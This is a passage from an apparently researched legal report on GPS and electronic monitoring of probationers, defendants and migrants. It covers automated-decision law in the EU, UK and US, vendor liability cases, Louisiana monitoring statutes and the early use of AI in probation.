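Massachusetts has developed the idea furthest. Since 2019 its courts have required an individual assessment before imposing GPS as a condition of probation, even for sexual offences where a statute makes it mandatory. A person who objects to GPS can still lose. In *Benjamin Tariri vs. Commonwealth* (2025), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld GPS for a man awaiting trial on charges that included embezzlement. Prosecutors had given specific reasons why monitoring him would help ensure that he came to court, according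 to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Appeals* (2025).

Police can also use location records for purposes unrelated to supervision. Bloomberg Law's *GPS Monitor Probe Not a ‘Search’, Massachusetts Justices Rule* (2025) reports a decision that let police retrieve a defendant's short-term GPS data while investigating a separate shooting. In the federal lawsuit *Simon v. San Francisco*, people awaiting trial objected to a similar practice, in which the sheriff shared their location data with other police agencies.

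In December 2025 the Massachusetts court considered how long monitoring can last. Richard Arnold had served ten years in prison for sexual offences against his children and was due to spend ten more on probation with GPS monitoring. After more than two years he asked a judge to remove the monitor, citing his compliance and his counselling programme's view that he posed a "very low risk". A state board had put him in its highest risk category, and his children said they still feared him. Nobody had yet set up exclusion zones to protect them.

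In *Commonwealth vs. Richard Arnold* (2025), the judge kept the probationer on a monitor and ordered geographic zones. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court sent the case back because the judge had not considered whether ten years of monitoring was reasonable. Prosecutors must justify the whole monitoring period, which can be shorter than the probation itself.

The court treated the length of monitoring as a matter of privacy and bodily freedom. Judges could also weigh the risk of error when they decide how long a monitor should stay on. Monitors in Massachusetts record a position every minute, or about 5.3 million readings in ten years, and each extra year adds 525,600 readings that could get the wearer's location wrong.

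## Do laws on automated decisions apply to monitoring alerts?

Laws on automated decisions mostly don't apply to monitoring alerts, or no court has yet established that they do. These laws generally apply only when no person plays a meaningful part in the decision, and laws on AI generally don't cover software that follows rules written by people. A typical curfew alert comes from a simple rule and a person reviews it, so it can fall outside both kinds of law.

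Suppose an officer opens the alert about the woman whose home receiver lost her signal at 7:20, looks at it for five seconds and clicks a button that sends a warrant request to a judge. The judge signs it, knowing only what the alert reported, and police arrest her that night. Her protection under these laws depends on where she lives and on whether a court would count the officer's five-second look as human review.

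### The European ban

In the European Union, the police and the authorities that carry out sentences come under *Directive (EU) 2016/680*, known as the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 11 bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can authorise such decisions by law if that law provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene. Immigration authorities generally come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead, and its Article 22 contains a similar ban.

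An arrest plainly has an adverse legal effect, so the argument would be about whether the decision was "solely" automated. Article 11 would apply if the software had sent the request itself and police had acted on it, but in her case an officer clicked to send the request and a judge signed it.

European data protection regulators adopted guidelines on the GDPR in 2017 that address token reviews. An organisation can't avoid the ban on solely automated decisions by inventing human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. An officer who forwards every alert after a glance would probably fail that test, but the agency's log would still show that a named officer had reviewed the alert. To prove that the review was a formality, a detained person's lawyer would need to know how long the officer spent on it and how often the same officer had rejected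 other alerts. The person might be released before anyone produced those records.

### Could the alert itself be the decision?

She could also cite *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling on credit scores by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

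The court disagreed. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The court held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, even though the lender makes the final decision on the loan. The judges reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to because it generally doesn't have the information.

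Much of this applies to an alert. Software produces the alert without human help, and Article 11 uses nearly the same words as Article 22. An explanation can also be missing, as it was when Thu Van Nguyen's probation officer had to rely on the vendor's assurance that Nguyen's alcohol readings were sound. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if the person doesn't invoke it, so the woman would not lose her protection if she didn't object that night.

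The "draws strongly" requirement is hard to apply to monitoring alerts. Banks turned down nearly everyone with a low score, whereas most alerts lead to no action. An agency whose staff dismiss 80% of alerts can argue that they hardly rely on them. That argument would perversely give agencies with worse equipment a stronger defence.

A court could avoid that result by looking only at the alerts that staff do not clear. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff clear 900 of 1,000 alerts by phone and request warrants for 95 of the other 100. Only 9.5% of all alerts lead to a warrant request, but 95% of the uncleared ones do, which looks much more like SCHUFA. The agency would reply that its staff tried to reach each wearer. That is a good reply if staff would have listened to an explanation, but a poor one if they only tried a number that goes to voicemail.

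Another difference is that SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, so each could say the other was responsible. A monitoring vendor usually handles data on an agency's behalf, so the agency is responsible under data protection law for both the alert and what its staff do with it. That weakens the court's concern about a gap between two organisations, but it doesn't help an officer who can't explain the reading.

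The SCHUFA reasoning is best read as covering alerts that staff forward almost automatically, but not those they investigate. The CJEU does not appear to have ruled on a monitoring alert, so this reading is not settled law.

If the argument succeeded, the arrest would need a law authorising the automated step, and a statute permitting ankle monitors might not be enough. The German court doubted that a national law on the use of scores also authorised companies to produce them. The CJEU added that any authorising law must require steps to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data, and must let people give their side and challenge the decision.

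An older case may be closer to the woman's situation. Biltgen (2024), a speech by a judge of the CJEU, discusses two people married to EU citizens. Spain turned them away because Germany had entered alerts about them, without giving reasons, in the Schengen Information System, a shared border and police database. In 2006, the court ruled that Spain should first have checked whether either person posed a genuine threat. The ruling does not govern curfew cases, because it rested on the family's free-movement rights and because people, not software, had entered the alerts. But it rejected the same practice of officials acting on an alert without checking further.

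### The AI Act and simple rules

The EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems. A key requirement is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. A system that only applies a rule such as "no signal for five minutes during curfew hours" is therefore excluded, however serious the consequences of an alert.

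A tool that uses machine learning falls under the Act, but the Act's demanding requirements apply only to uses on a high-risk list. The table shows how that list applies to tools an agency might use.

| Tool | An AI system? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Curfew or zone alert based on a fixed rule | Almost certainly not | No |
| Face match that confirms a user's identity at check-in | Yes | Probably not, because the list exempts simple identity verification |
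| Trained model that sorts likely true alerts from likely false ones | Yes | Unclear |
| Trained model that predicts whether a wearer will reoffend | Yes | Yes, unless it relies solely on profiling, which the Act bans |
| Trained model that predicts whether a migrant will abscond | Yes | Probably, under the migration heading |

The sorting model is harder to classify. The law-enforcement part of the list includes tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence when authorities investigate or prosecute offences. A late return home is usually a technical violation, not an offence, so a vendor could argue that its model is not on the list. But the model could still determine which alerts an officer sees.

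Under the Act, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not require them to phone the wearer, and it sets no minimum time for a review.

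None of this applies yet. The rules for these listed uses take effect on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the developers and users of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring them into line. A probation service could therefore run a reoffending model it already owns until then without meeting these requirements.

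### What changed in Britain

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Police and probation services come under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which Parliament wrote to implement the Law Enforcement Directive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended Part 3 to treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This is clearer than the European wording and makes it easier to argue that an officer's five-second review is not enough.

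But winning that argument now makes less difference, because the law has changed. Previously, an authority could take a significant decision by purely automated means only if a law required or authorised it. That restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information or a fingerprint that identifies someone. An alcohol reading might qualify as health data, but a missing curfew signal would not.

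The authority may automate other decisions if it informs the person and lets them make representations, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene. It can withhold these safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid hindering the detection of crime, as long as someone reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. In the woman's case, a court could find that the officer's glance was not a meaningful review and still find no breach of these rules, provided someone looked properly at the alert soon after her arrest.

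### Tags on migrants

British regulators and courts have dealt more with the tagging of migrants, which falls under the UK's version of the GDPR. From June 2022 to December 2023, the Home Office piloted GPS tags on up to 600 people who had arrived by small boat or other irregular routes. After a complaint from the campaign group Privacy International, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, took up the case. It issued the Home Office an enforcement notice and a warning for not sufficiently assessing the privacy risks (ICO, 2024).

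The ICO issued its enforcement notice after the pilot had ended and did not require the Home Office to delete the data. Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice* compares the department's internal policies from before and after the notice. Officials could still request the pilot's location trails, usually for periods of up to two weeks, and the department still kept most of them for six years. For other migrants on tags, the June 2025 policy continued to allow access to the full trail. Privacy International campaigns against tagging, but it based its analysis on the department's own documents.

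In *R (ADL) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024), the High Court found that the Home Office had breached some tagged migrants' human right to private life, in part because it had not properly reviewed whether they still needed a tag. Neither that ruling nor the ICO's notice depended on whether an alert was automated.

The Home Office is supposed to review each tag every quarter, and it uses software called the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool to help. Computer Weekly, drawing on a complaint by Privacy International, reports that the tool calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must wear an ankle tag, and then recommends whether to keep them on it or move them to a hand-held device. Staff used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days.

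The hand-held device is less visible than an ankle tag but not necessarily easier to live with. Medical Justice's *Government doubles down on experimental surveillance tech to track migrants* summarises interviews by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, in which users said the device vibrated at random up to ten times a day. They had about a minute to scan a finger, and a missed scan counted as a breach, which the Home Office then reviewed. At ten prompts a day, someone who missed 1% would have 36 or 37 recorded breaches a year. A recommendation to remove an ankle tag can therefore expose a person to a new source of alerts.

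Whether a caseworker's approval makes the recommendation a human decision depends on whether the caseworker can see the reasons for the score, has time to question them, and sometimes says no. According to Privacy International's *UK Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on electronic monitoring*, the caseworker can only accept or reject the recommendation and has no part in forming it. The caseworker's involvement can still be meaningful, since a judge who signs or refuses a warrant has the same two options. The share of recommendations that caseworkers reject would be useful evidence, though a low share could also mean that the tool is usually right.

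Privacy International's August 2025 complaint to the ICO covers this tool and another that helps select immigration cases for action (Privacy International, 2025). The group was still waiting for a decision when it published its analysis of the Home Office documents. A parliamentary committee has found too little evidence that GPS tagging works in immigration cases, and has asked the Home Office to review whether the tagging is proportionate.

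Outsiders have trouble testing any of this. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022) surveyed software in British criminal justice and found that even basic information about who used a tool, and how, was hard to get. Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026) describes "near total secrecy" around AI in the immigration system, with officials often citing national security when they refuse requests.

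### The duty to keep accurate records

Data protection law's older requirement that personal data be accurate avoids both gaps. It applies whether an alert comes from a simple rule or a trained model, and no matter how many people reviewed the record.

The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), published on 25 November, describes failings in Helios, a border watchlist system the Home Office launched in October 2024. Users could not correct errors themselves and had to report each one to whoever owned the original data, but the department had set up no proper way to do so. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record. In ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that no longer had the power to make the changes. The ICO found that inaccurate data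 had led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks.

The Home Office set up a temporary reporting system in October 2025. By the following March, officers had reported more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

A tagging agency has the same duty. If staff establish that a wearer was at home at 7:20, the record should no longer show a curfew breach, because another officer may later count it as part of a pattern. Enforcement is weak, and too slow for a wearer in a cell who needs an answer by the morning. The ICO's reprimand came more than two years after Helios went live and carried no fine.

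### The United States

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. As under SCHUFA, a quick human approval should not by itself take a system out of the category, because the output can still be a principal basis for the decision. Federal agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, train their operators, and offer a way to appeal. Senior agency officials can waive these requirements.

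The memo covers ICE, as part of the executive branch, but not the federal courts that run pretrial monitoring, nor any state or county. It therefore does not protect the woman in the example, who is on probation in an American county. It also uses a statutory definition of AI centred on systems that learn from data or handle unpredictable circumstances, which probably includes a face match in a check-in app but not a curfew rule.

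State laws on automated decisions have mostly focused on risk scores. Since 2019, Idaho has required developers of pretrial risk assessment tools to open their data and records to public inspection, and has barred them from claiming trade secrecy. A defendant in Idaho can examine the calculation behind a score that helped keep them in jail, but the statute gives them no such right over a location alert that sends them back to jail. Laws written for monitoring can apply more broadly than laws about algorithms. For example, Illinois requires prosecutors to prove intent in an escape case, whether the alert came from a radio receiver or a neural network.

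### Is criminal procedure enough?

Many lawyers would say that protection should come from criminal procedure rather than laws on automated decisions. Criminal procedure already governs arrests, and it does not matter to a judge whether the suspicion came from a machine or an informant. In England and Wales, a police officer who arrests someone for breaking bail conditions must have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and must bring the person before a court within 24 hours. American parolees and probationers have a constitutional right to hearings. The Law Enforcement Directive itself lets countries apply their own procedural rules when someone wants to see or correct data in a criminal case file.

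Adding another set of rules also carries a risk. A wearer who did enter a victim's street could challenge the arrest because the agency had mishandled a notice about automated processing. Staff who feared such a challenge might delay when a victim was in danger.

This argument is strong when a court decides whether to keep one person in custody. The judge can hear from the wearer and release them the same day, which no data regulator can do. It is weaker for immigration detention, where the agency that receives the alert can often make the arrest itself.

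Criminal procedure also deals poorly with faults that affect a whole programme. A judge hearing one curfew case has no reason to ask how many other alerts from the same equipment were false, and usually has no power to make the agency find out. Data protection and AI laws can require testing and error records before anyone is arrested, and the judge could then ask about those records. These laws would cover most monitoring alerts only if they applied whenever an alert can lead to detention, including when the software follows a simple rule and an officer has clicked "confirm".

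## Who is held responsible when a vendor's system is wrong?

Someone jailed over a vendor's mistake could sue the vendor, the agency that hired it or the officials who acted on its report, but each can blame another. In the main American lawsuits against private supervision companies, judges have been most willing to accept claims when the company made decisions that belonged to a court. They have been more lenient toward companies that only reported people to a judge, which is closer to what most monitoring vendors do. Under a Louisiana statute, a monitoring provider can be fined or jailed for deliberately withholding a real breach, but the statute sets no penalty for reporting a false one.

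### The companies and who pays them

Four companies dominated electronic monitoring in the United States in 2021, according to George Washington University's *New Study Casts Doubt on Electronic Ankle Monitors as Alternative to Incarceration* (2021), which summarises a review of records from 101 agencies. GEO Group, which also runs private prisons, owns the vendor BI Incorporated. SuperCom, a technology company, owns Leaders in Community Alternatives (LCA), which has run monitoring in Alameda County, California.

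The customer is sometimes the government and sometimes the wearer. *Louisiana lets ankle monitor companies off the hook for accountability* (Hagan, 2026) cites a National Audit Office figure of roughly £9 a day per wearer in England and Wales, where the government pays. Mississippi's corrections department agreed to pay its vendor, Sentinel Offender Services, up to $1,759,730 for the eleven months from July 2022, or about $3 a day per wearer. The PEER Committee notes that people on house arrest also paid the department $88 a month, which is nearly as much.

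In Alameda County, people on electronic monitoring paid LCA directly. The company was supposed to adjust its fees to income, but it charged $150 to enrol and $765 a month, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Edwards v. Leaders in Community Alternatives*.

Companies have different reasons to get things wrong, depending on how they are paid. A vendor that charges the person wearing the monitor loses a customer when that person goes to jail, so it has a reason to overlook breaches. A company that charges people on probation by the month has a reason to keep them on probation.

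Vendors also handle alerts and report breaches. Sentinel runs monitoring centres day and night and notifies Mississippi's officers of alerts. If an officer doesn't acknowledge a critical alert within 20 minutes, Sentinel's staff phone the officer and then work through a list of six other people at 20-minute intervals. In Louisiana, monitoring companies report breaches directly to the police, the prosecutor and the court. Courts also hire private probation companies to supervise people convicted of minor offences, and these companies' employees act as probation officers and start the proceedings that may put someone in jail. Much of the American case law on private supervision comes from disputes with these companies.

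### What the contracts cover

Sentinel's contract with Mississippi required it to provide "a turnkey electronic monitoring system". The PEER Committee lists 300 radio-frequency and 1,800 GPS devices, replacements for broken equipment, staff to detect violations promptly, a telephone helpline, alert notifications and training. The list sets no limit on false alerts, though other clauses of the contract may. The state had renewed the contract four times by 2023. The committee advised against another automatic renewal unless Sentinel gave more help with reports that would let managers oversee their officers.

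A contract can set a standard of accuracy. The 2026 purchasing agreement led by Nevada, for example, requires trackers to meet the national standard. But the right to enforce that requirement belongs to the agency that signed the agreement. A wearer is not a party to it and usually can't sue for breach, even if a device falls short of the standard and the wearer goes to jail as a result.

Two other contract terms affect who pays. An indemnity clause requires one party to cover the other's legal costs and damages, so a county that loses a lawsuit may be able to recover the money from its vendor. An insurance clause makes it more likely that the vendor can pay. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 784* (2026), which creates a home-detention pilot in Caddo Parish, requires vendors to carry at least $1 million of general liability insurance. Whether such a policy would cover a wrongful arrest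 depends on its wording.

A wearer needs the vendor's records to show that an alert was false. The Louisiana Legislature's *Electronic monitoring equipment*, the state's main statute on vendors, calls for rules that give judges and police access to all of a provider's monitoring records. It does not mention access for wearers or their lawyers, who would have to ask the court for the records.

### Los Angeles and the data nobody would certify

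The vendor may also decline to vouch for its own data. Los Angeles police served a search warrant on Securus, the county's contractor, to find out whether a 19-year-old defendant wearing a GPS monitor had been at the scene of a robbery. A Securus analyst replied that the company could not certify any of the data for that period. He wrote that the company would never put detectives in the position of using data "that we would feel uncomfortable testifying to". The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. man wearing GPS ankle monitor is accused of a robbery string* reports that officials said the county paid Securus around $350,000 a month.

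The analyst did not explain what was wrong with the data or how many other wearers it affected. His refusal was honest and may have prevented a wrongful accusation. But the probation department relied on the same system to supervise 1,438 people and had classed 402 of them as absconders. If the problem affected other devices, the department could have been acting against their wearers on data the vendor would not have sworn to in court.

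The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 858* (2026) normally requires a provider that reports a wearer for unpaid fees to send to the hearing someone who knows about the debt. It adds no similar duty to send someone who can explain the device when the hearing is about an alleged breach.

### Harper: when a company acts as the judge

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a person who brings a federal civil-rights claim against a company must show that the company was acting for the state. They must also show that the company's own policy or custom caused the violation, because the statute does not make employers liable for everything their employees do. A standing practice of forwarding alerts unchecked might meet this second requirement, but a single technician's carelessness would not.

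Judge Newsom wrote the leading opinion in *Harper v. Professional Probation Services* (2020) for the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In Gardendale, Alabama, people who could not pay a fine immediately went on probation with Professional Probation Services (PPS), which kept the first $40 of each monthly payment. The local judge signed an order stating the length of probation, then signed a second, blank form and gave it to PPS to complete.

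According to the plaintiffs, PPS used the blank forms to make sentences harsher. It extended Catherine Harper's probation from 12 months to 24, added $100 to another woman's fine and imposed extra conditions on a third. No judge reviewed the changes. Harper went to jail for failing to comply with the changes to her sentence.

The district court had dismissed the case because the judge had signed everything. The appeals court disagreed, and held that imposing a binding sentence is a judge's work, so PPS was acting for the state and had to be as impartial as a judge. PPS could not be impartial because its income depended on how long people stayed on probation. The judge's advance signature did not change this, since nobody with authority reviewed PPS's decisions afterwards.

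*Harper* is a weaker precedent for someone jailed on a false alert. A vendor that sends a reading to an officer, who then asks a judge for a warrant, has not imposed anything binding. The ruling would fit better if the vendor itself set the person's curfew hours, or if officials treated the vendor's finding of a breach as final.

The appeals court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and no court later tested them. The city and its judge had already settled and agreed to reforms. PPS then reached a confidential settlement, and the case ended on 29 November 2022, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Gina Harper, et al. v. Professional Probation Services, Inc., et al*. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Catherine Harper, et al v. Professional Probation Services, Inc* summarises another claim that the settlement left unresolved, that PPS often misreported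 people as non-compliant and that two plaintiffs went to jail because of it. This claim is much closer to a false alert, although the reports came from employees rather than devices.

### McNeil: the county pays

In Giles County, Tennessee, anyone on probation for a misdemeanour had to be supervised by one of two companies, Community Probation Services (CPS) or PSI. *McNeil v. Community Probation Services* (2021), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, describes PSI's agreement with the county as a one-page document that did not state how the company would earn its money. The county paid PSI nothing. One woman's probation order required her to pay a $45 monthly supervision fee, a $35 administrative fee and $15 for each appointment she missed without calling.

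The plaintiffs offered evidence that PSI made people report more often if they fell behind on fees, and that its officers started violation proceedings over unpaid fees alone. A judge who found a violation was likely to extend the probation, which brought PSI more fees.

CPS argued that it shared the state's sovereign immunity, which protects a government from being sued without its consent. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2020 because CPS worked for a county, and counties do not have that immunity. The court also said it knew of no private probation company that had ever used the defence successfully, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *McNeil v. Community Probation Services*. In 2021 the trial judge ruled that the due process claims against PSI could go to trial.

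The county settled before trial for $2 million, stopped funding probation through fees and, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Challenging For-Profit Probation Scheme in Giles County*, ended its contracts with both companies. HSPRD's *Federal Court Approves Class Action Settlement in Giles County Private Probation Lawsuit*, an account by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, adds that the county waived about $6.5 million in court debts. The companies took no part in the negotiations. The plaintiffs agreed to drop them from the case, and the court's decree does not bind the companies. Local taxpayers therefore compensated the people who had sued over the companies' practices.

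The company can also pay more than the county. In another Tennessee case, Providence Community Corrections agreed to pay $14 million and Rutherford County $300,000, according to Human Rights Watch's *Multimillion Dollar Settlement Casts Light on US Probation Abuses* (2017).

### Edwards: is it extortion to mention jail?

*Edwards v. Leaders in Community Alternatives* concerned fees for ankle monitors, not the accuracy of the devices. Wearers in Alameda County sued LCA in 2018, alleging that it used the threat of jail to extract payments they could not afford. They relied partly on RICO, the federal racketeering law that Congress passed to fight organised crime. RICO allows triple damages, but plaintiffs have to prove a pattern of specific crimes, such as extortion.

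The constitutional claims failed within five months. Judge William Alsup dismissed the due process claim against the county because the complaint did not plausibly show that officials knew of any misconduct by LCA, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Edwards v. Leaders in Community Alternatives, Inc*. This reasoning could give more protection to a county that never checks on its vendor than to one that does. In June 2019 Alsup also refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all wearers, because LCA's employees had said different things to different people.

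That left the racketeering claim, which he rejected in December 2019. LCA's staff had warned wearers that they could report non-payment to the court and that a judge could then jail the wearers. LCA was entitled to do this, and its staff had not claimed they could jail anyone themselves. The plaintiffs appealed in January 2020. The racketeering claim against PSI in *McNeil* failed for a related reason, because the company had a lawful claim to the fees.

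LCA's lawyer, Susan Coleman, told Dinzeo of Courthouse News that the company "had a legal duty to advise clients" of the consequences of breaking programme rules. That is a persuasive answer to a charge of extortion, but it applies only when a company passes on accurate information. Nobody in the case was arguing about a false reading.

### Negligence, defective products and immune officials

A person jailed on a false alert might do better with a negligence claim, which does not require proof of a crime or a constitutional violation. They would have to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused the detention. Causation is the hardest to prove because other people made decisions after the alert. In Michael Matthews's case, the Cook County sheriff's office pointed to the prosecutors' decision, and a vendor could add that a judge made the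 final decision.

Product liability law makes a manufacturer responsible for defects in a product's design, construction or warnings. But GPS drift affects even working devices that meet the national standard. The manufacturer could also argue that it had warned the agency about drift. A wearer would probably have a stronger claim over a feature the manufacturer could easily have improved, such as software that hid poor signal quality from the officer reading the alert.

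Consumer protection laws prohibit misleading claims about a product, but the agency usually chooses the device, so the wearer may struggle to show that the vendor's advertising influenced anyone's decision. Wearers who pay the vendor themselves are more like ordinary customers and might have a stronger case.

Suing the officials is even harder. American judges are immune from damages for their rulings. Officers have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. An officer who acted on an alert that looked routine can usually claim this protection.

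### When the vendor misses a real breach

Victims' families have a different problem, since the log may prove their claims. Marshall Rayburn was on bond in Louisiana in September 2021, accused of raping his estranged wife, Peggy, and a court had ordered him to stay away from her home. According to Hagan, he entered the exclusion zone five times in four days, and the system notified American Electronic Monitoring each time. The company did not tell the police. Rayburn then killed his wife, shot a neighbour and killed himself.

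Prosecutors only had to show that the equipment worked correctly and the company failed to act. A wearer contesting a false alert has to show that the equipment was wrong, usually with records that the vendor holds.

Even so, the prosecution was slow. A grand jury indicted the company and members of its staff in 2022, but a lower court ruled that the charges had no basis. KATC's *SCOLA ankle monitor company can be criminally charged in slaying* reports that five of the seven justices of the Louisiana Supreme Court reversed that ruling, without deciding whether anyone was guilty. In August 2026 an employee pleaded no contest and was convicted of negligent injury. The trial of two companies was due to start on 14 September, according to WBRZ's *Ankle monitor employee pleads no contest to negligence after St. Francisville murder-suicide* (2026).

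The district attorney, Sam D'Aquilla, compared monitoring staff to prison guards, who can face charges if they neglect their duties. Louisiana's current statute requires companies to report violations, although the same station reported that they have no legal obligation to do so.

### Louisiana's rules in 2026

A Louisiana provider must report a breach immediately, and no later than 30 minutes after verifying it. The duty covers exclusion zones, tampering, dead batteries and lost communications. A provider that intentionally withholds or delays the information faces a fine of up to $1,000 a day, capped at $10,000 for each instance or wearer, or up to six months in jail. It also cannot register in the state for five years.

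Starting the clock at verification helps wearers because it gives the provider time to phone them first. But the statute does not define verification or set a time limit for it. It also treats a lost signal as a reportable violation, even when poor mobile coverage caused it.

The rules for wearers are stricter. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Electronic monitoring programs*, adults pay for their own monitoring and must cooperate with any effort to diagnose a technical fault, which may include "reasonable detention by law enforcement". Officers can therefore hold a wearer while the company diagnoses the fault in its device. If a court issues a warrant for non-compliance, the wearer stays in custody until a hearing. After a third finding of non-compliance, the court must end the monitoring and send the wearer to custody.

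The 2026 amendments mostly protect vendors' income. A court cannot reduce a provider's lawful charges without the provider's consent, and a provider can stop serving a wearer who does not pay. In return, judges may not jail someone solely for non-payment and must put their reasons on the record.

Act No. 784 adds limited immunity for the Caddo pilot. To win a suit against the sheriff or the programme's partners, someone harmed by a participant must show by clear and convincing evidence that proper administration would have prevented the harm, and must also prove a specific failure, such as gross negligence. The Act covers partners under "cooperative endeavor" agreements, which the sheriff can make with public bodies and non-profit groups, so it is unclear whether a commercial vendor hired through bidding would qualify. The immunity does not cover suits by wearers over their own detention.

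Legislators have also tried to deal with conflicts of interest. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 729* (2026) bars elected judges, sheriffs and district attorneys, and their immediate families, from having a financial interest in a monitoring company. A separate bill, the Louisiana Legislature's *HB955* (2026), would have required providers to provide written certifications when applying to register, but the House returned it to the calendar on 7 May without a final vote.

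Enforcement has depended on prosecutors. In Baton Rouge, they alleged that a man awaiting trial for murder had broken his release conditions at least 967 times in under ten weeks, and that his vendor, Home Bound Monitoring, had reported none of the violations. Hagan describes text messages the man posted that appear to show an employee approving trips no judge had allowed. The company told the court he was not in violation because he had kept in touch with its office. If the allegation is right, an employee was changing the terms of a judge's order, as PPS allegedly did in Alabama, but in the wearer's favour. By July 2026, prosecutors had subpoenaed four of the eight companies the local court had approved, according to WBRZ's *Half of 19th JDC approved ankle monitor companies have been subpoenaed* (2026).

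### "The device only informs the officer"

The vendors' best general defence is that they supply information and public officials decide what to do with it. Mississippi's record gives this some support, since a company should not be held responsible for a warning that its customer ignored. Sentinel sent the alerts, but the state's officers documented no response to most of them. When officers did close an alert, they took 56 minutes on average, almost three times the state's standard.

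The defence depends on officials being able to check what the vendor tells them, and ICE failed to do so even when its own money was at stake. BI's inaccurate reports about who was wearing which device also affected its bills. TRAC found that the original figures for 2022 put daily technology costs at $361,218, which was 31% higher than the corrected figure of $276,222. TRAC could not tell from these figures how much ICE had actually overpaid. Since ICE did not notice an extra $85,000 a day in a contractor's figures, it is unlikely to notice one wrong entry about one person.

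### Do penalties for missed breaches produce false alerts?

A vendor that faces a penalty only for missing real breaches has a financial reason to forward every alert. Suppose an employee sees an alert with a 5% chance of being real. Withholding it would cost the company $10,000 if the breach were real, while forwarding it would cost nothing if it were false.

- Expected cost of withholding the alert: 0.05 × $10,000 = $500.
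- Expected cost of reporting it: $0.

The company should report the alert, even at a 1% chance. Spending $5 to call the wearer first would not be worthwhile, because reporting without a call is free. If each false report instead cost the company $1,000, reporting the alert unchecked would have an expected cost of 0.95 × $1,000 = $950, which is more than the $500 for withholding it. A $5 call that settled the question would then be by far the cheapest choice.

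Louisiana's law creates less pressure to report than this example, because the fine applies only to intentional failures and the deadline starts at verification. Vendors that charge wearers also lose income when one goes to jail. The allegations in Baton Rouge are of under-reporting despite the penalties, so that may be the bigger problem there for now. That could change if prosecutors start winning cases.

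A penalty for false reports would carry its own risk, since it might make an employee hesitate to report an alert outside a victim's home. A legislature could avoid most of that risk by penalising only reports that the vendor made no reasonable effort to check, and by exempting exclusion-zone alerts. Louisiana has asked its agencies to study a central registry that would count monitored people and violations in each area. To show whether penalties lead to more false alerts, the registry would also have to record how many reported violations turned out to be wrong.

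## Does human review still protect people as AI does more of the work?

Human review protects people when the reviewer learns something the software did not have, such as what the person wearing the monitor says on the phone. It does much less when the reviewer sees only the software's output and has a long queue of other cases. Most of the AI that probation services now use writes notes or matches records. Officials and vendors also want AI to predict breaches and sort alerts, so software would choose more of what the reviewer sees.

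### What AI does in supervision now

The Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* set out in 2025 how courts, prisons and probation in England and Wales would adopt AI. The ministry said in its press release that AI "predicts the risk an offender could pose" and informs decisions about tighter supervision. However, *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a 2026 paper for the probation inspectorate by McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, describes the use of AI in probation as limited and mostly administrative. The paper distinguishes AI from older statistical scores, which already influence sentencing. Zilka and colleagues noted in 2022 that every pre-sentence report included predictions of reoffending.

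The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a snapshot of progress up to September 2026, helps separate working tools from plans. The table also includes two ideas that nobody appears to use routinely there.

| Task | Tool or proposal | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising meetings | Justice Transcribe | In use by over 12,000 probation officers |
| Matching faces at check-ins | Online probation check-ins | Expanding, with staff verifying each match |
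| Comparing tag positions with recorded crimes | Acquisitive Crime Mapping Tool | Expanding after a pilot in 19 police areas |
| Answering questions about probation rules | Fred, a chatbot | Pilot in London, Norfolk and North Kent |
| Predicting breaches from compliance records | An AI assistant suggested by a 2025 sentencing review | Proposal |
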